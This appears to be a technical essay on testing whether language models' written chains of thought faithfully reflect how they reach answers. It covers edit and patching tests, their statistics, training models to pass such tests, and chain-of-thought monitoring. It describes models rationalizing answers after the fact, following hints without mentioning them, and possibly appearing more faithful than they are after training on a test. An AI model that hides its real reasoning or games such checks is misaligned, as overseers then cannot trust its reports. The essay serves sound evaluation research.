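Suppose a prompt includes a railway timetable, and a model writes "The train leaves at 9:40 and takes 50 minutes, so it arrives at 10:30". A tester changes the 50 in that sentence to 55, and the model still answers 10:30. The model may never have used its written steps, or it may have used them in the original run and then taken the 50 minutes from the timetable after the edit. In the second case, a faithful chain fails the test because the timetable gave the model another way to reach the same answer.

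The edit may also have been too weak, as when an inserted mistake is too implausible for a careful model to accept.

Neither passing nor failing a faithfulness test proves whether a chain is faithful, but a tester can make a failure more convincing by checking the test's other assumptions. If the model goes on to write that the timetable gives 50 minutes, it read the edited step and rejected it. If it ignores several edits of different sizes without comment, a weak edit is a less likely explanation for the failure.

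### What a single result is worth

How much a pass or a failure should change someone's mind depends on how often faithful and unfaithful chains pass. Suppose half of 1,000 chains are faithful, treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property for simplicity. Suppose also that 95% of the faithful chains pass a test, and that 80% of the unfaithful ones pass too, because most of them affect the answer. These rates are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

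| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful chains | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Unfaithful chains | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| All chains | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 chains that pass, 475 are faithful. Of the 125 that fail, 25 are. In terms of probabilities,

$$P(F \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.80 \times 0.5} \approx 0.54$$

$$P(F \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.20 \times 0.5} = 0.20$$

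A pass therefore raises the probability that a chain is faithful from 0.50 to only 0.54, while a failure lowers it to 0.20. A pass multiplies the odds of faithfulness by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and a failure divides them by 4, so it would take about eight independent passes to offset one failure.

Running more tests helps only if they can catch different kinds of unfaithfulness. If the results of ten tests are independent for chains of each type, ten passes multiply the odds by $1.1875^{10}$, or about 5.6, and the probability rises to 0.85. But if all ten share one blind spot, so that any chain that passes one test passes them all, the last nine results add nothing and the probability stays at 0.54. Changing 42 to 47, 48 and 49 in turn is close to this second case.

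A failure is not always the stronger evidence, however. Imagine a stricter test that only 40% of faithful chains pass, but only 5% of unfaithful ones. A pass now raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.89, and a failure lowers it only to 0.39. The reason is that the possible changes in belief have to balance when weighted by how likely each result is. In the original example, the balance is

$$0.875 \times (0.543 - 0.50) \approx 0.125 \times (0.50 - 0.20)$$

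If faithful and unfaithful chains pass a test at different rates, the rarer result changes the probability that a chain is faithful more than the common one does. A failure is therefore more informative than a pass on any test that most chains pass. A tester who wants informative passes needs a test that unfaithful chains rarely pass, even if many faithful chains fail it. Requiring the exact answer that an edit implies is a step toward such a test.

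### Testing the tests on edited models

To measure the two pass rates, a tester needs some reasoning chains known to be faithful and others known to be unfaithful. Nobody has this ground truth for an ordinary model's reasoning, which is why *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* describes existing faithfulness measures as proxies.

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, met the same problem with an older type of explanation, which scores each word of a text for its importance to a classifier's verdict. They proposed judging a measure by its diagnosticity, which they defined for two explanations $u$ and $v$ as

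$$D = P(\text{the measure prefers } u \mid u \text{ is more faithful than } v)$$

Estimating $D$ requires pairs whose correct order is already known. Chan and colleagues called this requirement a paradox, because people still disagreed about how to measure faithfulness. They solved it by pairing the output of established explanation methods with random importance scores, which are very unlikely to be more faithful. They proved, for example, that if each pair has less than a 5% chance of being in the wrong order, the estimate is off by less than 5 percentage points.

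Random words would not make a usable chain of thought. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava instead changed what the model believes. One version believes Rihanna is a researcher, and the other believes she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" should then be faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. The tester gives the same version both this explanation and "Rihanna is a lawyer" and checks which one scores higher.

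The study had three other tasks besides these fact checks. One used the analogy "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to France", and one version of the model no longer treats Paris as a capital, only as a French city. In another, the model counts the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". The answer is two both for an ordinary model and for one that classifies a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture. The last task used StrategyQA questions that require several facts.

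In the main experiments, the researchers made the edits by putting the false facts in the prompt, and they prepared the explanations in advance. These are the results for the tests of chains of thought, with Qwen 2.5 7B before the slash and Gemma 2 9B after it:

| Test | Fact checks | Analogies | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
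| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Guessing would give 0.5, and every test failed to beat that significantly in at least one of the eight cases. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 every time and significantly so in five cases, but its best score was only 0.609. No test significantly beat chance on the questions that require several facts, although there were only 200 of these, so a test would have needed roughly 0.57 to do so.

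The filler tokens test did very well on fact checks with Qwen but very badly with Gemma, where it gave the unfaithful explanation the higher score about 72% of the time. The scoring method may help explain this. The score is the answer's probability after the explanation minus its probability after a row of dots. If the dots are the same for both explanations, the second probability cancels out of the comparison, and the explanation that makes the answer more probable gets the higher score. That can be the unfaithful explanation if it is more persuasive.

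Zaman and Srivastava ran four of their study's seven measures on versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Some scores rose with model size on one task and fell on another.

### Why pass-or-fail tests score near zero

All the scores in the table come from graded versions of the tests, which measure how far the answer's probability moves. When the researchers recorded only a pass or a fail, the scores were far lower. On fact checks with Qwen, the score for the filler-token test fell from 0.824 to 0.008, and the score for the paraphrasing test fell from 0.561 to 0.278.

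Much of this drop comes from the treatment of ties. A test gets credit only if it scores the faithful explanation strictly higher, so a pair in which both explanations pass, or both fail, counts as a miss. Graded scores almost never tie, but pass-or-fail results usually do. Here is an invented set of 100 pairs:

| | Unfaithful explanation passes | Unfaithful explanation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation passes | 60 | 7 |
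| Faithful explanation fails | 3 | 30 |

The diagnosticity is 0.07, but it would be 0.52, slightly better than guessing, if a coin toss settled the 90 ties. A score close to zero therefore does not mean that the test reliably rates unfaithful explanations above faithful ones. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that graded measures are more diagnostic, but the tie rule exaggerates the difference. Ties are still a limitation of a pass-or-fail test, because it can't distinguish between two chains that both pass.

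In the full set of 100 pairs, faithful explanations pass 67% of the time and unfaithful ones 63%. With these rates in the earlier calculation, a pass raises the probability of faithfulness from 0.50 to 0.52, and a failure lowers it to 0.47. The diagnosticity score alone does not determine these probabilities. If faithful explanations passed in only 7 of the 100 pairs and unfaithful ones never did, the score would still be 0.07, but a pass would be conclusive evidence of faithfulness.

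### Whether the edits worked

The method depends on the edited model actually having the reason it is supposed to have. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava compared how well the model predicted the two explanations, assuming it should predict the faithful one better. It did so for nearly all the fact checks but for less than half of the analogies, probably because the models had learned too much about famous capitals for the edit to work. The researchers may therefore have labelled many of Gemma's analogy explanations the wrong way round, which makes CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 on them hard to interpret.

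The check is also rather easy to pass. If the prompt states that Rihanna is a researcher, the model will give the word "researcher" a higher probability afterwards, whether or not it uses that fact in its answer.

These pass rates would apply to short explanations of artificial beliefs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such ground truths are tied to particular tasks and constructions, which limits how far they generalize. A test that can distinguish "researcher" from "lawyer" may be unable to detect that a model fitted a long mathematical derivation to a hint.

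### Comparing scores with human labels

Human judgment offers another comparison, and on one set of labelled chains the usual reading of a failure turned out to be backwards. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used the human labels from FaithCoT-Bench, which classify chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful. They examined a test that deletes each written step in turn and averages how far the answer's probability moves:

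$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|\,P(a \mid \text{chain}) - P(a \mid \text{chain without step } i)\,\big|$$

Here $a$ is the original answer and $T$ the number of steps. A higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful chain. But among 633 chains from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, a randomly chosen unfaithful chain scored higher than a randomly chosen faithful one about 65% of the time. The average scores were as follows:

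| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.230 | 0.405 |
| Wrong answer | 0.371 | 0.397 |

The reversal was strongest for right answers. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has genuinely solved a problem can work out a missing step again, so deleting the step makes little difference, whereas a rationalization tied to a particular answer cannot be repaired this way. If they are right, the exception Duhem's argument allows for was the normal case here, and a low score on a correctly answered question was evidence for faithfulness.

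To check this without human labels, the researchers collected chains in which a model switched from a wrong answer to a hinted right one without mentioning the hint, and compared them with chains from questions the model had solved unaided. The hinted chains scored higher about 61% of the time for Llama and 75% for Qwen. Two problems weaken this evidence. The unaided chains come from questions the model can solve, so it should be good at replacing missing steps in them, as the researchers acknowledge. Also, when the researchers asked the hinted questions once more without the hint, the models got 59% of them right, so not all the hinted chains are rationalizations.

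The labels are also flawed, because annotators could read a chain but could not observe the computation behind it, and they probably knew whether the answer was right. They marked 45% of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with right answers. Whether the answer was wrong predicted the labels at least as well as any of the algorithmic measures did. GPT-4o-mini, which read each chain without being told the right answer, predicted them better still. This would make sense if the annotators also relied mainly on how a chain reads.

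The labels do suggest a less arbitrary starting point than 0.50. The annotators judged about 86% of the chains with right answers to be faithful, and about 55% of those with wrong answers. With the pass rates of 0.95 and 0.80 from the earlier example, a pass would raise these figures to only 88% and 59%. Checking whether the answer is right would change the estimate much more than running the test.

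### Training a model to pass

Pass rates also change if developers train a model on the test. Suppose training raises the pass rate of unfaithful chains from 80% to 95%, the same as for faithful ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a chain is faithful by 0.95/0.95, or 1. Either result leaves the probability at 0.50, so the test no longer provides any information about faithfulness.

The developer would see the overall pass rate rise from 87.5% to 95%. But it would rise by the same amount if training had made every chain faithful without changing the test's pass rates for faithful and unfaithful chains. The developer cannot tell these two outcomes apart from the score alone, and so has to look at how the training works or use a different test.

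Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, trained three open models to rely more on their written steps. Their method replaces one step with an irrelevant fact from a collection of about 350,000, rewrites the fact in the style of the original step, and lets the model continue. The score for step $i$ is the resulting drop in the log-probability of the original answer $a$:

$$s_i = \ln \frac{P(a \mid q, c)}{P(a \mid q, c_i')}$$

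where $q$ is the question, $c$ the original chain and $c_i'$ the altered one. The researchers then trained each model on altered chains that scored between 0.5 and 8, giving more weight to higher scores. They left out chains below 0.5 because the model had usually ignored the irrelevant fact or corrected itself. Chains above 8 were usually incoherent.

The model therefore learned only from continuations in which an irrelevant fact had disrupted its reasoning, not from those in which it had recovered. This is a good way to make answers respond to edits, but it is less clear that it makes unedited chains more faithful, because a model that derives its answer from its written steps could still recognize an irrelevant sentence and ignore it.

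In one *LIFT* example, the question is whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a type of dance music, at a funeral. The prompt already states that funerals are sombre and don't usually involve dancing. Before training, replacing a step in Qwen3-4B's chain had no effect on the answer. Swaroop and colleagues take this to suggest that the answer was predetermined, but the model could also have used the facts in the prompt directly. After training, the average score was about 3, which means that an irrelevant sentence made the right answer roughly 20 times less likely, although the prompt still contained everything the model needed.

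Training without any reward for right answers produced the highest scores. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B scored 3.14 on GSM8K, compared with 1.33 under the standard settings, but its accuracy was 39% instead of 87%. Swaroop and colleagues report that the standard settings caused no significant loss of accuracy compared with training models only to answer correctly. This is broadly true, but Mistral 7B had 41% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 50% for its comparison model, and the published margins of error do not overlap.

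### Whether the gains carry over to other tests

If training only taught a model to satisfy one test, its scores on different tests should not improve. *LIFT* reports two measures that the researchers did not train on. One replaces a step and keeps the later steps unchanged, and the other deletes a step and everything after it. Both increased for all three models on all three sets of questions. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, for example, the first rose from 0.30 to 0.71 and the second from 2.54 to 3.87.

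This makes it likely that the models came to depend more on their text, rather than just becoming sensitive to one type of edit. But all three measures work by damaging the chain and checking for a drop in the answer's probability, so they miss the same kinds of failure, and System C would score well on all of them. Swaroop and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could appear more faithful than it is, and recommend human review or independent validation where safety matters.

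Gains carried over less well in *CASE*, which combines training with a change to how the model answers. The training examples include chains that argue for a different answer, with that answer attached, and questions with a misleading hint or with the question itself removed, for which the right answer stays the same. When the model then gives its final answer, a mask prevents it from attending directly to the question. The researchers also tried the training and the mask separately. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy:

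| Measure | Neither | Training only | Mask only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that change with a contrary chain | 96.2% | 99.4% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| Answers that change with a new question but the old chain (lower is better) | 35.8% | 23.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Answers that change with filler tokens | 4.2% | 7.8% | 61.0% | 63.6% |
| Early answering score, from 0 to 1 | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.266 | 0.281 |

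Training improved the two measures that resemble the training examples. It hardly affected the other two, except on StrategyQA, where it made them worse. Training without the mask lowered the share of answers that changed with filler tokens from 71% in the untrained model to 33%, but raised the share that changed with a contrary chain from 61% to 99%. Anyone who looked at only one of these measures would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

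Nearly all the improvement on the filler-token and early-answering tests came from the mask, and it follows partly from the mask's design. Once dots replace the chain, the masked model can access the answer options but not, directly, the question. A model guessing among four options would change its answer about 75% of the time, so a rate of 61% may show little more than that the mask is working.

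Unlike a higher score from training, however, the mask guarantees something about the mechanism, because it closes the direct path from the question to the answer. *CASE* acknowledges that the mask leaves another path open, since the activations at the written steps can carry information from the question that the words don't express. The paper also cites Zaman and Srivastava's study to justify using filler tokens and early answering, claiming that the study shows these tests to be among the most reliable. The study's results do not support this, since early answering scored above 0.5 in only two of the eight cases and filler tokens in four, whereas paraphrasing did so in all eight.

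The broadest evidence on transfer comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They had three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters write several chains for each question, and scored the chains with a single test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. Finally, they measured the trained model on other tests:

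| Trained on | Measured on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One test that alters the text | Another such test, OpenbookQA | 45 of 72 |
| One test that alters the text | Another such test, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |
| A test that alters the text | Unlearning, both question sets | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Tests of the text, OpenbookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | Tests of the text, LogiQA | 23 of 25 |

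If training on one test did not affect another, about half of the 72 cases, or 36, would improve by chance. So there was some transfer between the tests that alter the text, but it was unreliable. For instance, gains did not consistently carry over between adding mistakes and paraphrasing, which is understandable because the two tests have opposite pass conditions.

Transfer to and from the unlearning test was more consistent, and Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the better target for training. The result is encouraging because the test alters the model's parameters instead of its text and is harder to satisfy with the same trick. But the gains were small. Their graded version of the unlearning test measures the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. On OpenbookQA, training on filler tokens raised this share by about 4 percentage points, and training directly on unlearning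 by about 5. The table also counts any increase as an improvement, however slight.

Sun and colleagues left out hint tests because the results depend heavily on how one judges whether a chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Their experiments therefore cannot show whether training made the models more likely to mention an influence they would previously have omitted. A developer could find out by keeping a hint test out of the training and running it on the model before and after, scoring it the same way both times.

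## Claims about influence that a passed test supports

A developer who has run a faithfulness test still has to decide what to write about the result. "The model's reasoning is faithful" claims too much, but a pass can support narrower claims about how the written steps influenced the answer. Here are five, roughly from weakest to strongest, with invented numbers in the examples:

| Claim | What the test needs | A sentence a report could print |
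|---|---|---|
| (a) The written steps were not idle | Edited runs, and unedited reruns for comparison | "Altering one step changed 61 of 100 answers. Rerunning the model without an edit changed 4." |
| (b) A step's content influenced the answer | An answer predicted in advance, and control edits | "After 70% of edits, the model gave the answer that the new step implied. After control edits, it did so 3% of the time." |
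| (c) One model responds more than another | The same questions, edits and scoring for both models | "On the same 200 questions, model X followed 70% of edits and model Y followed 45%." |
| (d) A particular rival explanation is false | A change for which the rival predicts a different response | "The model did not take these answers from the note. They stayed the same when we changed the note and let it write new steps." |
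| (e) Few edits of this type would fail | A random sample of prompts and edits | "With 95% confidence, at most 1% of such edits to such prompts would fail." |

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a "licensing statement" to claims about written reasoning. The statement lists the links that a conclusion needs, such as those from the model's computation to its written steps and from those steps to the answer, and marks each as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if evidence supports every link, and conditionally licensed if some links are assumed but none are unsupported. After a model passes an edit test, a developer could mark the link from the steps to the answer as supported, but would still be assuming the link from the computation to the steps.

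The scheme can give a developer a better verdict for not running a test than for running an inconclusive one, as its worked example about a tutoring assistant shows. The researchers had tested the link from computation to steps without a clear result, so they marked it unsupported and the conclusion unlicensed. They had not tested the link from steps to answer, so they marked it assumed and the conclusion that relied on it conditionally licensed. A separate label for inconclusive results would fix this flaw.

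### Effects of a step and of its content

Claim (a) requires little more than comparison with a baseline, but the baseline can account for much of the effect. Li, Ma and colleagues found a direction in the activations of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that tracked whether its reasoning identified a security flaw in some code. Removing this direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. Two runs without intervention produced identical texts, so the intervention clearly had an effect. The evidence that this direction mattered more than a random one was borderline (p = 0.051).

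For claim (b), the tester has to predict the new answer before running the model. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane had a program work out the expected answers to their lookup questions from the text, and it confirmed all 1,000. When they patched a step, up to 19% of answers changed to something other than the predicted name. Those changes are evidence for claim (a) but not claim (b).

A predicted answer is useful only if the model is unlikely to give it by chance. On a yes-or-no question, any disturbance that changes the answer produces the predicted one. With four options, a random switch to another option would match the prediction a third of the time. StrategyQA contains only yes-or-no questions, so tests on it depend entirely on their control edits to support claim (b).

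### Comparing models

Claim (c) can be true even if the test gives the wrong rate for both models. If patching misses a tenth of the real dependence in each, both rates are too low but their order is still right. However, both models need to be tested with the same protocol. When Young applied three classifiers to the same chains of thought, the highest and lowest rates for a single model differed by 2.6 to 30.6 percentage points, depending on the model. A 20-point difference between models tested in separate studies could therefore come entirely from the classifiers.

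Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested both models with the same protocol. The patching rate was about 22 points higher in Qwen3-4B than in Qwen3-1.7B, with a margin of error of about 6 points. But they used only correct runs, and the larger model had nearly twice as many, so they partly compared the models on different questions. The gap was also 7 to 11 points for chains of two lookups and 45 to 49 points for chains of six, so the overall figure depends on the mix of lengths. It would be better to report the gap separately for each length, using only questions both models answered correctly.

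The choice of measure can even reverse the order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compared Qwen3-8B with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek 54.3%. One of the paper's own measures blocks the model's access to the chain of thought $C$ when it answers, and calculates how far this moves the probabilities of the answer $A$ to the prompt $P$:

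$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\;\big\|\;p(A \mid P)\big)$$

By this measure, DeepSeek depended more on its written steps. The paper treats the reversal as a fault in the measure, because the more faithful model should have scored higher. That may be right, but acknowledging a hint and depending on the written steps are different properties. Anyone reporting claim (c) should therefore state which response the tester measured.

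### Excluding a rival explanation

To support claim (d), the tester has to start with the rival explanation and find a change for which it predicts a different answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) precisely defines two explanations for chains with a prompt, one written step and a solution. The solution depends only on the written step in stepwise reasoning, and only on the prompt in skip-step reasoning. If the prompt, step and solution all agree, both explanations fit, so, as the paper notes, such a chain can't be used to distinguish real step-by-step reasoning from an explanation after the fact.

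The tester can create a disagreement by combining a prompt with a step from another prompt. For example, the question "What is 47 × 6?" could be followed by "280 + 49 =", which is a step for 47 × 7. A model that reasons stepwise will answer 329, and one that skips the step will answer 282.

An answer of 329 rules out skip-step reasoning in that run, so the tester can report that the model did not ignore its written steps. The model may still have rationalized, because System C would also answer 329.

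The rival explanation also has to be specific enough to test. If the explanation is that the model copies the note, the tester can change the note and see whether the answer changes with it. No result can exclude the explanation that the model uses some hidden shortcut, because a shortcut that vague implies no particular result.

### How often the test would fail

Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts at random from a large collection, makes one randomly chosen edit to each chain of thought, and gets 300 passes. The true failure rate is probably low but may not be zero.

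Medical researchers have the same problem when none of the patients in a small trial has a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive an upper bound for this case. If the true rate is $\pi$, the chance of seeing no events in $n$ independent trials is $(1-\pi)^n$. The upper bound $\pi_u$ is the rate at which this chance falls to some small value $\alpha$, usually 5%:

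$$(1-\pi_u)^n = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_u = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

For 300 edits, this gives $1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$, or about 1%. For other sample sizes, the bounds are:

| Edits, all of which passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The formula assumes that the edits are independent. If the tester makes five edits in each of 60 chains, and the edits within a chain always pass or fail together, there are only 60 independent trials and the bound is 4.9%. The formula also assumes no failures. With three failures in 300 independent edits, the bound rises to about 2.6%. Published tests usually have far more failures. In Qwen3-4B, about 12% of the 873 text edits by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane failed, so the bound would be about 14% even if all the edits were independent.

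A system can rarely fail the test and still often be unfaithful. System C would pass all 300 edits, so its failure rate would have the same 1% bound, although all its chains are unfaithful. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, gives a similar warning about trials that find no side effects. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied.

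For faithfulness tests, thoroughness is the chance $s$ that an unfaithful chain fails. If a share $u$ of chains is unfaithful, the overall failure rate is at least $u \times s$. A 1% bound on failures therefore gives

$$u \le \frac{0.01}{s}$$

If unfaithful chains fail the test at a rate $s$ of 20%, at most 5% of chains are unfaithful, but if $s$ is only 1%, the formula allows every chain to be unfaithful. Measuring $s$ for an ordinary model requires a ground truth, which human judgments can't supply, according to *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*.

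This is also why researchers disagree about whether pass rates overstate or understate faithfulness. Tutek and colleagues call the pass rate of their unlearning test a lower bound on true faithfulness, because the test can miss faithful reasoning. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating pass rates on text-editing tests as upper bounds. A pass rate is a lower bound on the share of faithful chains if unfaithful chains never pass, and an upper bound if faithful chains always pass, but neither assumption is safe in general.

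### New models, tasks and prompts

The 1% bound applies only to prompts and edits drawn in the same way as the original 300. Extending it to other prompts and edits requires premise 6, that what holds in the tested cases also holds in the untested ones. A larger sample of the same kind of cases does not support that premise.

A claim about influence that holds on one task may not hold on a harder one. Qwen3-1.7B's patching rate was less than half as high on chains of six lookups as on chains of two. A tester who sampled only two-lookup questions would have missed this drop, however many they sampled.

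Further training can also invalidate the result of a passed test. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems that contained no hints, and adding wrong hints only when testing it. As ordinary training went on, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed. A developer who had tested an early version might have had no reason to expect this, since the training included no hints.

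Whether a test finds influence can depend on the wording of the prompt. Li, Ma and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model a history question about Pope Urban II, and it answered correctly. It switched to a wrong option when the prompt said a Stanford professor endorsed that option, but not when the prompt presented the same option as the user's own belief. A test that used only the second wording would have found no influence for the chain of thought to mention.

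A tester can make the bound apply more widely by sampling from several tasks and prompt styles, but a mixed sample can hide a weak group. If only 10 of the 300 prompts ask for computer code, the bound for that group alone is 25.9%.

### Combining tests

Repeating a test gives a more precise pass rate, but excluding another rival explanation requires a test with different blind spots. The imaginary systems that answer "What is 47 × 6?" illustrate this. System A calculates in writing, B also keeps an unwritten estimate, C chooses its steps to match a note, and D answers without using its written steps.

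| What the tester changes | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 becomes 48 | 288 | 288 | 288 | 282 |
| 42 becomes 420 | 660 | 282 | 660 | 282 |
| The note becomes 292, and the system writes new steps | 282 | 282 | 292 | 282 |

The large edit and the changed note together distinguish A, B and C from one another. They don't distinguish B from D, since both systems answer 282 in both tests, so the tester also needs the small edit. Across all three tests, each system gives a different set of answers.

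This only works for systems the tester has thought of. Suppose System E silently works out 282 as 50 × 6 − 18, writes "240 + 42" to fit, and then reads its answer off the written sum. E gives the same answers as A in all three tests, although it wrote its steps to support an answer it already had. It would also give the same answers as A if the tester changed the question or replaced the activations for 42. To detect E, the tester would have to look for the answer in the model's activations before the model starts writing, as Cox and colleagues did. Even then, the tester might be detecting only a first guess.

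Combining different types of intervention can still support a stronger version of claim (b). A text edit leaves a visible inconsistency, a patch can put the model in an unnatural state, and an input change might affect the answer without going through the written steps. If all three lead to the same predicted answer, a flaw in one of them is unlikely to explain the result.

The tests have to agree on the same questions, and averages can't show whether they do. In the lookup experiment with Qwen3-4B, about 75% of steps passed both the text edit and the patch. Patching the fact in the prompt, which is similar to changing the input, worked in 83% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane do not report the share of steps that passed all three, but if these figures cover the same steps, it could be anywhere from 58% to 75%.

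Agreement between interventions also doesn't show how much of the influence the tester has found. Three interventions could agree that a written step matters even if most of the influence doesn't pass through it. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, for example, patching selected tokens accounted for less than a fifth of the effect of changing the prompt.

### Answers computed only from the written steps

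A developer can build a system whose answer has to depend on the written steps, instead of testing whether it does. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the work into two stages. A language model translates the question into a program with comments in ordinary language. A separate solver, such as a Python interpreter, runs the program to produce the answer. If a car park has 3 cars and 2 more arrive, the model writes code that adds the two numbers, and Python returns 5.

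The program completely determines the answer in every run, so the developer doesn't need to test a sample of edits to show that the answer depends on the program. If someone changes the 2 to a 4, Python will return 7.

The guarantee covers only the second stage. Lyu and colleagues say that the translation stage is "still opaque", since nothing explains why the model wrote that program rather than another. System C could read 282 on the note and write a program that adds 240 and 42. For questions that require knowledge, the model also supplies facts that the program relies on. To determine whether a pear would sink in water, the program compares their densities, and a model that had already decided the pear floats could supply a density that fits that answer.

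The guarantee doesn't cover the comments either, because the solver ignores them. A comment could describe a different calculation from the one in the code.

One of their experiments gives some evidence about the first stage. Using OpenAI's Codex model, the system solved 72.3% of the GSM8K mathematics problems. When the solver was removed and the model had to state the answer itself after writing the program, accuracy fell by 50.8 percentage points. The model had therefore written many correct programs without being able to work out what they would return, and it can't easily fit a program to a right answer it doesn't know. This argument doesn't apply to a robot-planning task, where removing the solver slightly improved accuracy.

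A faithful program can also be wrong. Asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model correctly answered "True", but its chain stated that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. *Logic-LM* (2023), which translates logic problems for a similar solver, describes its reasoning as guaranteed to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Strictly, the solver's answer follows from the formulation even when the formulation is wrong, but a wrong formulation doesn't accurately represent the question.

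A single syntax error can stop a solver, so some later systems use a language model instead. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two of them. In SymbCoT, a model translates, plans, solves and verifies, and in FLARE, a model simulates running the program. This gives up the solver's guarantee, because a model that simulates a program can return something the program would not.

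*Moxia* (2026), a system for mathematics, instead gives the language model very little to do. Ordinary code solves the problem and records each step as it runs, and another component turns the record into an explanation without access to the problem. On one counting question, the language model supplied only the numbers $n = 7$ and $k = 3$. Such a system leaves much less unexplained, but it can only solve problems for which somebody has written the code.

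Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, keep the reasoning in ordinary language. Their model reads the question and writes a chain of thought, then answers from that text alone, with the question removed. No activations carry over from the question, which closes a path that the mask in *CASE* leaves open. The restriction reduced accuracy somewhat. The trained model solved 57.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 63.3% for a similar model that could still see the question. On a general knowledge exam, the scores were 55.5% and 68.7%.

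Viteri and colleagues claim that this makes the text sufficient for the answer, without claiming that the text mirrors the model's computation. The model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a chain to justify it, as System E does. They consider this unlikely, partly because hard problems require more computation than the model can do while reading. That argument is stronger for long sums than for multiple-choice questions that the model can answer from memory.

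They also found that the chains helped other models predict the answer, including the much weaker GPT-2, and concluded that the text contains real reasoning rather than a private code. But a chain that only stated the answer would help other models too. Deleting every sentence that states the answer, and passing only the remaining text to the second stage, would show how much of the benefit comes from the rest of the chain.

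## Prediction and monitoring without proof of faithfulness

A developer may not need a full account of how a model reached its answer. A bank might only want to predict how a model will treat the next loan application, and a security team might only want to notice when a model cheats. Written reasoning can help with both even if it is incomplete. Researchers can test whether it helps by comparing an observer's predictions with what the model does.

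### Simulatability and monitorability

An explanation's simulatability is how well it lets an observer predict the model's outputs. Most studies use a version that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls counterfactual simulation. The observer sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a changed question.

A false explanation can help a reader predict a model's decisions. Suppose a model rejects loan applications from certain postcodes but writes that it rejects people with low incomes. If most people in those postcodes have low incomes, a reader who believes the explanation will predict most of the decisions correctly.

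Conversely, steps that pass an influence test can lead to wrong predictions. System C passes such a test, although it fitted its sum, "240 + 42 = 282", to a note with 282 on it. A reader who had seen this sum would expect C to answer 288 to "What is 48 × 6?", but C would answer 282 if the note still had that number on it.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI define monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's ...". Someone chooses the property in advance, such as whether the model used a leaked answer. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same definition.

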